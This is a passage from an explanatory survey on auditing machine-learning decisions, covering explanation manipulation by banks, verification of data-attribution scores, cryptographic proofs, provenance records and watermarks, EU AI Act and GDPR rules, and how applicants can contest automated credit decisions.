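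*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) calls these situations adversarial. In a cooperative situation, such as a developer debugging her own model, the person producing the explanation also wants it to be right. Repeated dealings can also give a provider a reason to be accurate, because people stop trusting someone whose explanations keep turning out wrong. But an applicant refused by a bank normally gets only one explanation, so the bank risks little by misleading her.

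### How a bank can choose its explanation

The bank can mislead an applicant without lying, because a complicated model's decision has no single correct explanation. On German Credit, a standard set of loan records with 20 features, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each person. Each describes a change that would have reversed the model's decision. If one involves the applicant's sex and another the size of the loan, the bank can send her the one about the loan.

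The bank can also choose the explanation method, its settings and the baseline population for SHAP. A regulator could prescribe all three, but the bank would still choose the model, and models that make nearly the same decisions can have different explanations. Bordt and colleagues trained two models on a diabetes dataset and found that they agreed on 94% of their predictions, but their SHAP scores differed even for a patient for whom they made the same prediction. On German Credit, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another that had reached the same decision. A bank could therefore train several equally accurate models and keep the one with the most convenient explanations, and an outside examiner would find it hard to object to the choice.

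A dishonest bank can also manipulate the explanations of its model's decisions. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed on three datasets that a classifier can decide purely by race or sex while its LIME and SHAP explanations look unbiased. *SHLIME* (2025) is a later attempt to make the two methods resist such manipulation.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that explanations produced after a decision can't settle disputes between opponents. An examiner can at best check that the explanation is consistent with the decision. An examiner with more access would learn more by testing the decisions directly, for example by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's race. If the public isn't willing to give the bank any discretion, they say, the only solution is to forbid models that need a separate explanation and use ones that people can understand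 without one.

The advice to test decisions directly is good for disputes about how a model treats its inputs, but it is harder to follow for disputes about training data, because the examiner would have to retrain the model.

### Halving every score

Karchmer and colleagues consider a company that trains a model on data from many owners and pays each owner in proportion to an attribution score. The company computes the scores itself, because accurate scores may take thousands or millions of retrainings, which the owners can't afford.

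Suppose there are only two data owners, A and B, and the output is a number between −1 and 1 (all the figures are invented). The output is predicted by adding an owner's score if the training set includes that owner's data and subtracting it if it doesn't. The true scores are 0.6 for A and 0.2 for B. At $1,000 a point, the company owes A $600 and B $200. It halves both scores and pays A $300 and B $100.

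| Training data | Actual output | Prediction from true scores | Prediction from halved scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.4 |
| B only | −0.5 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| A only | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The true scores are off by 0.1 every time, so their average squared error is 0.01. No other scores can do better, because B's data raise the output by 0.6 when A's data are present but only by 0.2 when they aren't, and one score for B can't match both. The halved scores have an average squared error of 0.11.

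An owner with modest resources could retrain the model on a few random subsets and measure that 0.11. But she wouldn't know whether 0.11 is bad, since some outputs are hard to predict from separate scores even if the company is honest. In Karchmer and colleagues' illustration, the check finds an error of 0.22 but can't show that scores with an error of 0.022 exist. The linear datamodeling score wouldn't help either, since it measures only how well the predictions are ordered.

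A company that divides a fixed sum among the owners gains nothing by halving all the scores. But it could slightly raise the scores of a few favored owners, and the added error might be too small for anyone to notice.

### Measuring the best achievable error

The remedy that Karchmer and colleagues propose is to compare the reported scores with the best possible ones:

gap = error of the reported scores − smallest error that any scores could have

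The checker accepts the scores if the gap is no larger than a tolerated error ε. In the example, the gap is 0.11 − 0.01 = 0.10, so the halved scores fail if ε is 0.05.

The checker needs to know the smallest possible error without computing the best scores, and an algorithm that Saunshi and colleagues published in 2022 makes this possible. It trains models on pairs of random subsets. For each owner, the second subset copies the first with probability ρ, and otherwise includes or omits the data at random. Multiplying the outputs of the two models and averaging over many pairs gives

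h(ρ) = B₀ + B₁ρ + B₂ρ² + B₃ρ³ + …

B₀ is the square of the average output. B₁ is the part of the variation that separate scores can explain, and the later terms come from interactions among two, three or more owners. An interaction between two owners carries over to the second subset only if it copies both of them, which is why that term shrinks as ρ². When ρ is small, the interactions nearly vanish, so a few measurements there are enough to estimate B₀ and B₁. When ρ is 1, the two subsets are identical and h(1) is the sum of all the terms. Therefore

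smallest possible error = h(1) − B₀ − B₁

In the example, the outputs average zero, their squares average 0.41, and the curve is h(ρ) = 0.40ρ + 0.01ρ². The smallest possible error is 0.41 − 0.40 = 0.01, which matches the table. The calculation doesn't separate A's share of the 0.40 from B's, so it can take far fewer retrainings than computing the scores.

It still takes about 1/ε³ retrainings. Karchmer and colleagues make the company do most of them, using two messages:

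1. The checker sends the company a list of about 1/ε³ random training subsets, with a random seed for each. It secretly picks about 1/ε² of them to check.
2. The company trains a model on every subset and sends back all the models, along with its attribution scores.

The checker then retrains the models it picked and rejects the scores if any retrained model doesn't match the company's version. If they all match, it uses the company's models to estimate the smallest possible error. It trains about 1/ε² more models of its own to measure the error of the reported scores, and compares the two errors.

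With ε at 0.1, and ignoring constant factors, the company would train 1,000 models and the checker would retrain 100 of them, chosen at random. If the company faked 50, the checks would miss every fake less than 1% of the time. If it faked only ten, they would miss every fake about a third of the time, but ten wrong models in a thousand barely affect the estimate. Karchmer and colleagues prove that the combination works however much computing power a dishonest company has.

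### What the guarantee leaves out

The checker's work grows as 1/ε² and doesn't depend on the size of the dataset or the number of owners. Checking many outputs at once adds little work. But reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the number of retrainings from about 100 to about 10,000, and even one retraining is usually impractical for a large language model.

The checker needs a small ε because a provider can cheat within the tolerance and still pass. Reducing every score by a fraction c adds c² × B₁ to the error. In the example, reducing the scores by a third adds 0.044, so a checker with an ε of 0.05 might accept them. To be sure of catching a 10% reduction, the checker would need an ε of about 0.004, which requires roughly 62,500 retrainings.

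Cheating a single small contributor is even easier. If the novelist's true score is 0.01 and the company reports zero, the error rises by only 0.0001, and a guarantee precise enough to rule that out takes about 100 million retrainings. Karchmer and colleagues recognize that an owner may care whether her score is correctly ranked above someone else's. But their guarantee covers the scores as a whole, so it could hold even if the company reported her score as zero.

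An honest company can also fail the check if it used influence functions or another approximation because the best scores took too much computation. The gap may then be large, and the checker can't tell a poor approximation from fraud. Karchmer and colleagues suggest choosing ε with this in mind, but a larger ε also leaves more room for cheating.

The protocol also rests on demanding assumptions. Both sides have to agree on the training set, the model's architecture and the training procedure, and the checker needs the data and the means to retrain. The output has to stay within known limits. The checker needs a way to decide whether two models match, which isn't trivial because parallel processors can produce slightly different models from the same seed. The company has to hand over every model it trains for the test, which many companies would refuse to do. If the company trained on the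 novelist's book but left it out of the agreed training set, the protocol wouldn't expose this. The work is a mathematical proof without experiments, so nobody has shown how large the constant factors are in practice.

### Proving that an explanation came from the committed model

Karchmer and colleagues considered using cryptography to prove that the company had computed its scores correctly. They decided against it, partly because it would take a lot of computation and partly because the proof would still be valid if the company got bad scores by running the right calculation on skewed subsets.

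Proof of a correct calculation would still be real progress for a loan applicant, because a bank that keeps its model secret can make decisions with one model and compute explanations from another. The applicant can't detect this by looking for inconsistencies, since she would need many other customers' decisions and explanations.

Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, combine two cryptographic tools to prevent such a swap. A commitment is a short string that the bank publishes. It reveals nothing about the model's weights, but the bank can't later find different weights that fit it. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a calculation on secret numbers was correct without revealing the numbers. The procedure works like this:

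1. Before it receives any applications, the bank commits to the model's weights and fixes the settings of the explanation method, which is a version of LIME.
2. The applicant sends her data and a random number. The bank combines her number with one that it committed to earlier, and the result determines which altered copies of her application LIME will use. Neither side can therefore pick copies that suit it.
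3. The bank returns the model's decision, the LIME scores and a proof.
4. The applicant's software checks the proof against the published commitment.

The proof covers the model's output on every altered copy. For LIME's weighted sum, it shows only that the bank's fit is close to the best one, which takes less computation than repeating the fit.

Yadav and colleagues tested this on three datasets about income and credit, using 300 altered copies per explanation. On a server with 64 processors, producing a proof for a neural network took at most about a minute and a half. Checking it took 0.12 seconds, and the proof was at most about 13 kilobytes. They also tested a variant, BorderLIME, for applicants so far from the borderline that every altered copy gets the same decision and LIME has nothing to explain. BorderLIME first searches for a nearby application with the opposite decision and explains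 the model's behavior there. Producing a proof for BorderLIME took 4.85 minutes.

The applicant could easily run her side of this on a phone. It is less certain that the bank could run its side, because the networks tested had only two layers of 16 units, or fewer than a thousand parameters, and the other models were forests of five or six decision trees. Some credit models are simple, but these results provide little evidence about a language model with billions of parameters.

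The commitment answers part of Bordt and colleagues' objection, since the bank can no longer pick a method or a setting after seeing who has applied. But it can still pick them beforehand, and it can train a model that makes biased decisions but whose explanations look harmless. Every proof from such a model would pass. Yadav and colleagues say preventing this would take a further proof of how the bank trained the model. Other researchers have worked on proofs of this kind.

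### Records made along with the output

A system can also record provenance as it produces an output, which gives investigators something to work with when a dispute arises later. The available records prove different things, and people can lose each of them in different ways:

| Record | What it can prove | What it can't prove | How people lose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | What the provider recorded about the input, the documents and the model | That the entries are true, or that the output depended on a document | The provider deletes or rewrites it |
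| Signed metadata | Who signed the record, and that the record and the content haven't changed since | That the signer told the truth | Someone copies the content without the metadata |
| Watermark in the output | That the content probably came from a generator using a certain key | Which sources it depended on, or that unmarked content is human work | Someone edits or rewrites the content |
| Watermark in the training data | That a marked concept probably contributed to the output | Whether unmarked works contributed | The developer never adds it, or editing destroys the trace |
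| Proof of inference | That a committed model computed this output from this input | Why it did so, or what it trained on | Someone alters the output or discards the proof |

A log is most useful as the starting point for a test. If a chatbot's log shows which passages were in the tenant's prompt and which version of the model answered her, an investigator can run that version again without the lease and see whether "60 days" disappears. But the provider writes the log, so it could falsify entries. One safeguard is for the provider to give an outsider a daily hash of the log, a short string computed from the file's contents that would change if anyone edited them. The provider then couldn't rewrite old entries unnoticed, though it could still have recorded something false in the first place.

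The draft EU AI Act that Bordt and colleagues examined listed log-keeping among the duties for high-risk systems, which include some used in education, employment and law enforcement. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), an amendment has moved the deadlines for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, so nobody can count on having these logs yet.

#### Signed metadata

C2PA, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, publishes an open standard for signed metadata. Its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* describes a credential that identifies an AI output as the work of a trained model. The credential can also contain the prompt, the time and a link to a separate credential for the model, which can list the training datasets with a hash of each. An image or video can carry its credential inside the file, but a screenshot of the image doesn't carry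 it. Other files may need a separate "sidecar" file, which is easy to leave behind.

The dataset hashes could help the novelist if a company signs them before anyone complains and a court later orders it to disclose its training data. Her experts could then check that the disclosed files are the ones it listed. The same hashes could identify the agreed training set that Karchmer and colleagues' protocol requires. But a company that trained on pirated books could leave them off the list it signs, and the signature would still be valid.

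#### Watermarks

A watermark, such as Google's SynthID, hides a pattern in the content itself, so it can survive copying. A common design for text uses a secret key to mark half the vocabulary as preferred at each step, and the generator chooses preferred words slightly more often. Suppose a 200-word text would contain about 100 preferred words by chance, and a watermarked one contains 130. A count that high would occur by chance less than one time in 10,000, so someone with the key can be fairly confident that the generator wrote the text. If an editor then replaces half the words, the count falls to about 115, which would occur by chance about one time in 50. That is too weak to support an accusation, and paraphrasing or translating the text could remove the pattern entirely.

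If only the provider holds the key, the public also has to trust the provider's detector. A dishonest provider could deny that its system wrote a defamatory article, and nobody else could check.

Watermarks of this kind identify a generator, but Adobe Research has tried to make them identify training data too. *TokenTrace at CVPR 2026* (Collomosse, 2026) describes an experimental system that attaches watermarks to training tokens associated with visual concepts, such as a style or a character. TokenTrace then checks a generated picture for traces of those watermarks and can recover several concepts from it. An earlier Adobe system, EKILA, matched generated pictures to training images by visual similarity. Two later ones, ProMark and CustomMark, put invisible watermarks in the training data.

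Collomosse presents the change from similarity to watermarks as a move toward causes. A watermark does seem better evidence than similarity, since a picture can resemble a painting by coincidence. But recovering the mark for a painter's style doesn't show that the picture depended on her work, because the model might have learned the style from unmarked imitations. Collomosse gives no accuracy figures. The method also works only if the developer adds the marks, so a dishonest company can defeat it by leaving them out.

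#### Proofs of inference

A proof of inference uses the same cryptography as ExpProof to show that a committed model turned a given input into a given output. It could expose a company that charges for a large model and secretly runs a smaller one. Yadav and colleagues cite many systems that produce such proofs, including one for a network with 512 layers. Unlike a log or a signed statement, the proof doesn't require anyone to trust the company's account of the calculation. But it doesn't show whether the answer depended on the tenant's lease, because either way the model calculated it correctly from the same prompt.

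### The EU's marking duty

Most of these records are optional, but the EU now requires one kind. Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the outputs in a machine-readable format and make them detectable as artificially generated or manipulated. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Article 50* explains that the marking must be reliable, robust and compatible with other systems, but only as far as current technology allows. Providers may also consider the cost and the type of content. The duty doesn't apply to systems that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially change what the user put in, or to uses that the law authorizes for detecting or prosecuting crimes.

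The duty took effect on August 2, 2026, for systems placed on the market from that date. Providers of older systems got until December 2, 2026, to comply, as Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page from Slovenia's regulator, notes that the extra time did not apply to the Act's other transparency duties, such as labeling deepfakes.

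Hamit (2026), in *EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated content take effect*, reports that companies outside the EU have to comply if people use their systems' outputs inside it. Violations can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Content produced before August 2 doesn't need a label.

The European Commission has also published a code of practice on how to comply. It is voluntary, but Jones Day expects it to become an important reference point for showing compliance (*European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice*, 2026). About 190 companies and organizations had signed it by the end of July, according to Hamit. Google, one of the signatories, is developing marking systems that use both SynthID and C2PA's credentials. Anthropic has set out how it will mark Claude's text, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (2026), and experts have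 rejected claims that watermarking makes AI writing worse.

The marking duty should help someone who wants to know whether a photograph is real. It helps the novelist or the tenant much less, because a provider can comply by marking every output as artificial without recording which documents or training data the output depended on. Mondaq suggests that metadata, watermarks, prompts and generation logs could all become relevant in future litigation. The prompts and logs would be the most useful of these for testing what an output depended on, but Article 50(2) doesn't require providers to keep either.

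## Contesting a decision with an explanation

Suppose a bank refuses an applicant a loan and explains the refusal honestly and in full. She can accept the decision and change her circumstances so that she qualifies next time, for example by paying off a credit card before reapplying. Researchers call this recourse. Or she can argue that the bank got her case wrong and should reverse the decision, for example by showing that it counted someone else's debts as hers. They call this contestation.

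If the refusal was a mistake, advice on recourse can harm her, because she may spend a year saving to fix a problem she never had. Huang and Grote (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that recourse and contestation also require different information. Recourse depends on things a person can change, such as her savings, but evidence of discrimination usually involves things she can't, such as her race or age. Recourse also assumes that the decision was sound, so the bank loses little by helping, whereas contestation is adversarial in Bordt and colleagues' sense.

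### Counterfactual explanations and Anchors

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have reversed the decision, such as "you would have got the loan if your income had been $5,000 higher". Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed the idea in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017). As the title suggests, the software doesn't need the model's parameters. It runs the model on altered versions of the applicant's data x and looks for

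x_c = the input closest to x for which the model makes a different decision

Whoever defines "closest" has to choose, for example, whether an extra $1,000 of income is a smaller change than an extra year at the same address, and a different choice can produce a different explanation. Most software also finds a close input rather than the closest one.

Anchors, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2018, work the other way around. An anchor is a set of conditions that is nearly enough to guarantee the decision, whatever the rest of the application contains. Its precision is

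precision = similar applications that meet the conditions and get the same decision / similar applications that meet the conditions

An anchor might be "less than two years at the current address and a loan of more than $20,000", with a precision of 0.95. To test the anchor, the software generates many applications that resemble the applicant's and meet both conditions, and the model rejects 95% of them.

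Wachter and colleagues expected such explanations to help with contestation as well as recourse. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) credits *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) with the most detailed account of how that might work. In that account, the applicant compares the explanation with her own sense of how lending ought to work. If the explanation shows that asking for a larger loan would have improved her chances, she has reason to think something is wrong with the model.

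### Four levels of contestability

Freiesleben and colleagues agree that something is wrong with the model in such a case, but deny that this is enough to overturn her refusal. To explain why, they distinguish the bank's actual decision from two decisions it would like to make. Ideally it would approve exactly the people who will repay. Since nobody can know that in advance, the bank accepts some risk and sets a threshold τ. The decision her true data x warrant is then to approve her if

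p(x) > τ

where p(x) is the real probability that someone with those data will repay. The bank doesn't know p either, so it approves her if p̂(x̃) > τ, where p̂ is its model's estimate and x̃ is what the bank has on file. The decision can therefore go wrong because the model is inaccurate, because the file is, or because even accurate data don't settle whether a person will repay.

This gives four levels of contestability, here from strongest to weakest:

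| Level | What is wrong | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The bank refused her, but she would repay | Facts about her that the model didn't consider |
| Epistemic contestability | The bank refused her, but her true data warrant approval | Wrong data on file; disagreement among equally good models |
| Somewhere contestability | The model makes a wrong decision about someone with similar data | A counterfactual or an anchor that conflicts with a sound intuition |
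| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is off for someone with similar data | A LIME explanation that conflicts with a sound intuition |

Only the top two levels concern the decision about the applicant, so only they give grounds for reversing it. At both levels, she holds the bank to its own aims. She could also argue that the threshold is too high or the aims are unjust, but Freiesleben and colleagues leave those arguments aside. They expect people to settle most disputes by negotiation instead of in court, and a bank that wants to lend to people who will repay should be willing to listen to evidence that she will.

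### Why an absurd explanation may prove only a nearby error

Freiesleben and colleagues trained a model on the German Credit records and looked for the refused applicant with the closest counterfactual. This applicant had asked for 1,344, and the model would have approved a request for 1,382. The result is absurd because the model would treat nearly identical applications differently and approve only the larger loan. LIME also linked a larger loan to approval, giving the loan amount a positive weight of 0.06.

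The applicant might object that a bank should treat nearly identical people alike. If that rule applies here, exactly one of the two decisions is wrong, but the wrong one could be the approval.

In a slightly adapted version of one of the paper's counterexamples, a bank has a single number x for each applicant, and the applicant's true probability of repaying equals x. The bank's threshold is 0.50. Its model estimates the probability as 2x when x is below 0.5 and as 2 − 2x otherwise, so the estimate rises and then falls as x increases.

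| True probability | Model's estimate | Model's decision | Warranted decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 0.48 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 0.26 | 0.52 | Approve | Refuse |
| 0.74 | 0.52 | Approve | Approve |
| 0.76 | 0.48 | Refuse | Approve |

The applicants at 0.24 and 0.76 are both refused, and each receives a counterfactual showing that the model would approve someone almost identical. Both can correctly object that the model has made a mistake. But the refusal was correct for the applicant at 0.24, so fixing the model would not help her. It would mean refusing her neighbor at 0.26 too.

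A conflict over the direction of an effect can be even weaker evidence that a decision was wrong. For an applicant whose x is 0.60, the model's estimate is 0.80 and falls as x rises, so LIME would show that a higher x lowers her chances. The model is wrong about this, since a higher x should help, but it still correctly approves her and everyone else with x between 0.5 and 0.7.

Freiesleben and colleagues call such conflicts a very weak signal because most models make errors somewhere. This seems too dismissive of the counterfactual. If the bank should have treated both applications alike, one of the two decisions is wrong, and without further information the chance that it was hers might be about half. The bigger problem is that the rule often doesn't apply. Any bank that uses a threshold has to separate people with nearly equal probabilities, such as 0.499 and 0.501, so even a perfect model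 would produce pairs like this. The paper gives the example of two similar applicants aged 17 and 18, only one of whom can legally take out a loan.

Anchors have a related problem. In another German Credit example, a simpler model refused all 83 past applicants who met an anchor about their checking accounts and loans of more than 31 months. Ten of the 83 also met a rule that people with certain savings should get loans of that length. If the rule is sound, the model was wrong about those ten, but the person who received the anchor may not be one of them. If she were, she wouldn't need the anchor, because meeting the rule would already show that her refusal was wrong. Few conditions are sufficient for approval, though. Even a very high salary may not be enough if the applicant has large debts.

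The model that preferred the larger loan was also a poor one. Freiesleben and colleagues let it overfit the training data, and it classified only 68% of new applicants correctly. Approving everyone would have been correct about 70% of the time, since 700 of the 1,000 people in the dataset were good credit risks. The example therefore shows that an explanation can expose an absurd pattern, but not how often this would happen with a model a bank would actually use.

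### Incorrect data about the applicant

Suppose a bank approves anyone whose estimated probability of repaying is above 0.50, and its model gives an applicant 0.46. The bank's file lists her salary as $42,000, but she earns $54,000, and with the right salary the model would give her 0.58. The bank has also trained ten equally accurate models, and using the salary on file, six of them would approve her. (All of these numbers are invented.)

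The wrong salary is her best argument. She has to prove that she earns $54,000, which she can do with payslips, and that the correction would change the decision. The bank cannot easily argue that its model might be wrong to approve her at 0.58, because it relied on the same model to refuse her at 0.46. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that the decision is epistemically contestable in this situation, assuming the model makes the warranted decision when it has the right data.

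She first has to discover that the salary is wrong. To show that correcting it matters, she then needs "what-if access", the ability to run the model on a limited number of inputs she chooses.

An explanation might help her do this. If every extra $1,000 of salary adds 0.01 to the estimate, the bank could tell her she would have got the loan with a salary of $47,000. Since she earns more than that, she would know at once that the file was wrong. But the bank could just as truthfully tell her she would have got the loan if she had asked for $3,000 less. She might then borrow less than she needs and never find the mistake.

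Huang and Grote make the same point with a hypothetical mortgage applicant, Aisha, whose bank has the wrong debt-to-income ratio on file. Because such errors tend to be random, no procedure for choosing a counterfactual can ensure that Aisha gets the one that reveals the error. They recommend that the bank show applicants the data it holds and ask whether the data are correct.

Once the loan applicant has found the error, she still needs to know how it got there. The bank may have taken her salary from a credit agency's file that lists her previous job. A clerk may have mistyped it. Or a script may have filled in a missing value with the median, as happened with passenger 234's age in Missier and colleagues' Titanic data. Freiesleben and colleagues mention other possibilities, such as duplicate entries in a credit history or court records that belong to someone with the same name.

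These causes need different remedies. A clerk's typing mistake may affect only this application, but an outdated agency file could lead the next bank to refuse her too, and a faulty script could affect every applicant whose salary was missing. An explanation of the model's decision can't distinguish these causes, because the model receives $42,000 in every case. She needs the provenance of the input, a record of who entered the salary, when, and from what source, to identify the cause.

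### Equally good models that disagree

Training a model involves many arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, so the same procedure can produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about a particular person. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. Bordt and colleagues warned that a bank could exploit it, but Freiesleben and colleagues use it to help applicants.

They prove that

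probability that a randomly drawn model is wrong about her ≥ min(share that approve, share that refuse)

Six of the ten models approve her and four refuse. If the warranted decision is to approve, the four are wrong, and if it is to refuse, the six are wrong. Either way at least 40% of the models are wrong, so the bound is 0.4.

This number describes how unreliable the bank's procedure is in her case, not a 40% or 60% chance that her refusal was wrong. If only four models had approved her, the bound would still be 0.4. She has to argue that the bank has no good reason to trust the model that refused her over the six that would have approved her. That is a strong reason to review her case but a weaker reason to reverse the decision, since the bank has no better reason to trust the six.

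The result also depends on how the bank selects the models. They have to be drawn at random from the same training procedure, without regard to her data, or the bank could pick ten that agree with its decision. Even a random sample of ten tends to underestimate the disagreement. It would also help her to know why the models disagree. If their estimates are all close to 0.50, she is a borderline applicant. If they range from 0.20 to 0.80, the data leave her chances of repaying very uncertain.

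The proof assumes that the data on file are correct, and here they aren't. The ten models split six to four on an applicant who earns $42,000, which isn't her real salary. If the bank reran them with the correct figure and nine approved her, the bound would fall to 0.1, even though her case for the loan would be stronger. So she should get the data corrected before she asks the bank to compare models.

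### Evidence that the model didn't consider

Even if the salary were right and all ten models refused her, she might have relevant evidence that the application form had no field for, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job. Freiesleben and colleagues call this overruling evidence if considering it would change the decision. They compare it to the handwritten notes and earlier drafts that a student might show a professor who accuses her of cheating. A professor would normally consider them, but an automated system has no input for them.

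Their argument rests on the principle of total evidence, which holds that people should base their beliefs on everything they know. They also prove that more information about applicants never increases the expected number of wrong decisions, as long as the estimates are the best possible both with and without it.

Applying this to one applicant is harder. The bank has no model that takes the job contract into account, so she has to persuade an employee that the contract raises 0.46 above 0.50. The proof also assumes that the bank has the extra information about everyone, but in practice people submit only what helps them. An employee who reads only favorable letters could easily approve too many loans. Some people whom a bank wrongly refuses have no evidence to offer. The paper's example is an applicant who looks certain to default but will later win the lottery.

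An explanation can help someone work out what evidence to submit. In a hypothetical case from Huang and Grote, a hospital's model predicts that a man named Yaojun has a high risk of chronic fatigue, and the counterfactual explanation is that his risk would not be high if he weren't vegan. The prediction is reasonable for most vegans, whose diets tend to contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder whose patients tend to have too much iron, so this reasoning doesn't apply to him. The counterfactual shows him which part of his medical history matters, but he has to know a good deal about nutrition and his illness to see this.

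### When a counterfactual is a good reason to object

Huang and Grote are somewhat more hopeful about counterfactuals than Freiesleben and colleagues, partly because they require less of an explanation. They distinguish evidence strong enough to overturn a decision from evidence strong enough to trigger a review, and count a decision as contestable if the person has enough for a review. By that standard, a model that approves 1,382 and refuses 1,344 surely warrants a review. Selbst and Barocas can therefore be right that explanations enable people to contest decisions, even if explanations alone rarely show that a decision was wrong.

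The papers differ mainly on discrimination. Huang and Grote consider an applicant who would have got a job interview if he had been white, with everything else about him unchanged. This counterfactual is evidence about how the model treated him, and his complaint doesn't depend on whether he would have been good at the job. They think the counterfactual may be sufficient grounds for demanding that the employer revoke the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues don't deny this, but their four levels cover only errors of fact and so understate how strongly a counterfactual can support a discrimination complaint.

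An applicant may not get the counterfactual he needs, because an employer, like a bank, can choose which one to send. Suppose one more year of experience would also have got him the interview, and the software counts this as a smaller change than a change of race. Huang and Grote argue that he should still be able to rely on the counterfactual about race, because the choice of distance measure shouldn't decide whether he has a complaint.

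Changing one characteristic at a time can miss discrimination. A model might reject a nonwhite woman, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept a white man with the same record. Even if each characteristic has only one alternative value, there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations to change for n characteristics, or 3 for two and 31 for five. If none of these changes reverses the decision, the model may still discriminate through a substitute for one of the characteristics, such as ZIP code in a segregated city.

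The counterfactual is often only part of the case. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder and was rejected for low-skill service jobs, which led to a discrimination lawsuit over personality tests. It would help him to know that a better test score would have got him an interview. But he would also need to show that his illness caused the low score and that it had little to do with the work. Behm had reports from earlier jobs showing that his illness hadn't affected his performance, but another applicant given the same counterfactual might not.

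Huang and Grote therefore propose that people choose their own counterfactuals by querying the model a limited number of times, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the system. This is close to the what-if access that Freiesleben and colleagues recommend. The loan applicant could enter her real salary, then change her sex or race and see whether the model's output changes, so the bank would no longer decide which explanation she gets.

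The number of queries has to be limited because someone who makes enough of them may be able to reconstruct the model or infer other people's private data. Case workers also cost money. And the bank would still have to prove, as in ExpProof, that it is running her queries on the same model it used to refuse her.

### Rights under EU law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. A bank, for example, may use such decisions if they are necessary for a contract or if the customer explicitly agrees, but it must let the customer ask for a person to intervene, express their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) also entitles the customer to "meaningful information about the logic involved". A right to an explanation of the decision appears only in recital 71,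 which is part of the non-binding preamble.

The agency that computes a credit score often isn't the company that refuses the customer. The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed this in its 2023 SCHUFA ruling. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that, under the ruling, the score itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when making or ending a contract with the person.

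In February 2025 the CJEU ruled on what the customer must be told, in a case from Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Her credit score was in fact good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). The judgment, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), recounts that Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data had equal weight in it. An Austrian court found in 2019 that this was insufficient, but the city of Vienna declined to enforce the decision.

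CK sued again, and an Austrian court appointed an expert to decide what she needed. The expert's list included the data about her, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The company would also have to list the scores it had computed with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, which is unusual because it would let her check whether the explanation was true.

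According to the press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU then ruled that the GDPR requires the company to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm isn't enough. It could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. A company that claims a trade secret has to show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

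These rights are useful to the applicant whose salary was recorded incorrectly. Article 15 entitles her to a copy of her data, which would show the $42,000. If the bank got the figure from someone else, Article 15 also entitles her to any available information about its source.

Freiesleben and colleagues say the GDPR arguably gives people a right to all the evidence they recommend providing. They read the right to express a point of view as covering overruling evidence, and the right to an explanation as covering what-if access and disagreement among models. Their argument is strongest for the data on file, because people have a binding right to see them. It is weakest for disagreement among models, where they rely partly on a recital under which companies should minimize errors. To show such disagreement, a bank would have to train models it doesn't otherwise need, which they acknowledge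 could be a significant burden.

Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, if the decision significantly affects someone and she thinks it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* notes that evaluating people's creditworthiness is a high-risk use. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also covers decisions that a bank employee bases on a model's output. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

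Formally, Article 86 has applied since August 2, 2026. The amendments that took effect that July postponed the main rules for high-risk systems, which are in Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. For Annex III uses, those rules now apply from December 2, 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). But Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* says the amendments don't change the dates of obligations they don't specifically address.

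A bank might still object that the postponed sections include the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, so Article 86 cannot apply to any system until December 2027. It could also argue that its model is too old to be covered. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) explains that systems already in use before the new date generally come under the high-risk obligations only if their design changes significantly. Until a court or regulator settles these questions, an applicant whose refusal was fully automated has a stronger case under the GDPR.

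## Using explanations in deliberation

Explanations can help people make decisions as well as contest them afterward. Deliberation means weighing the reasons for and against the options before deciding, alone or in a group. A bank employee deliberates when she compares a model's recommendation with an applicant's file, and so do neighbors who discuss whether to close their street to cars.

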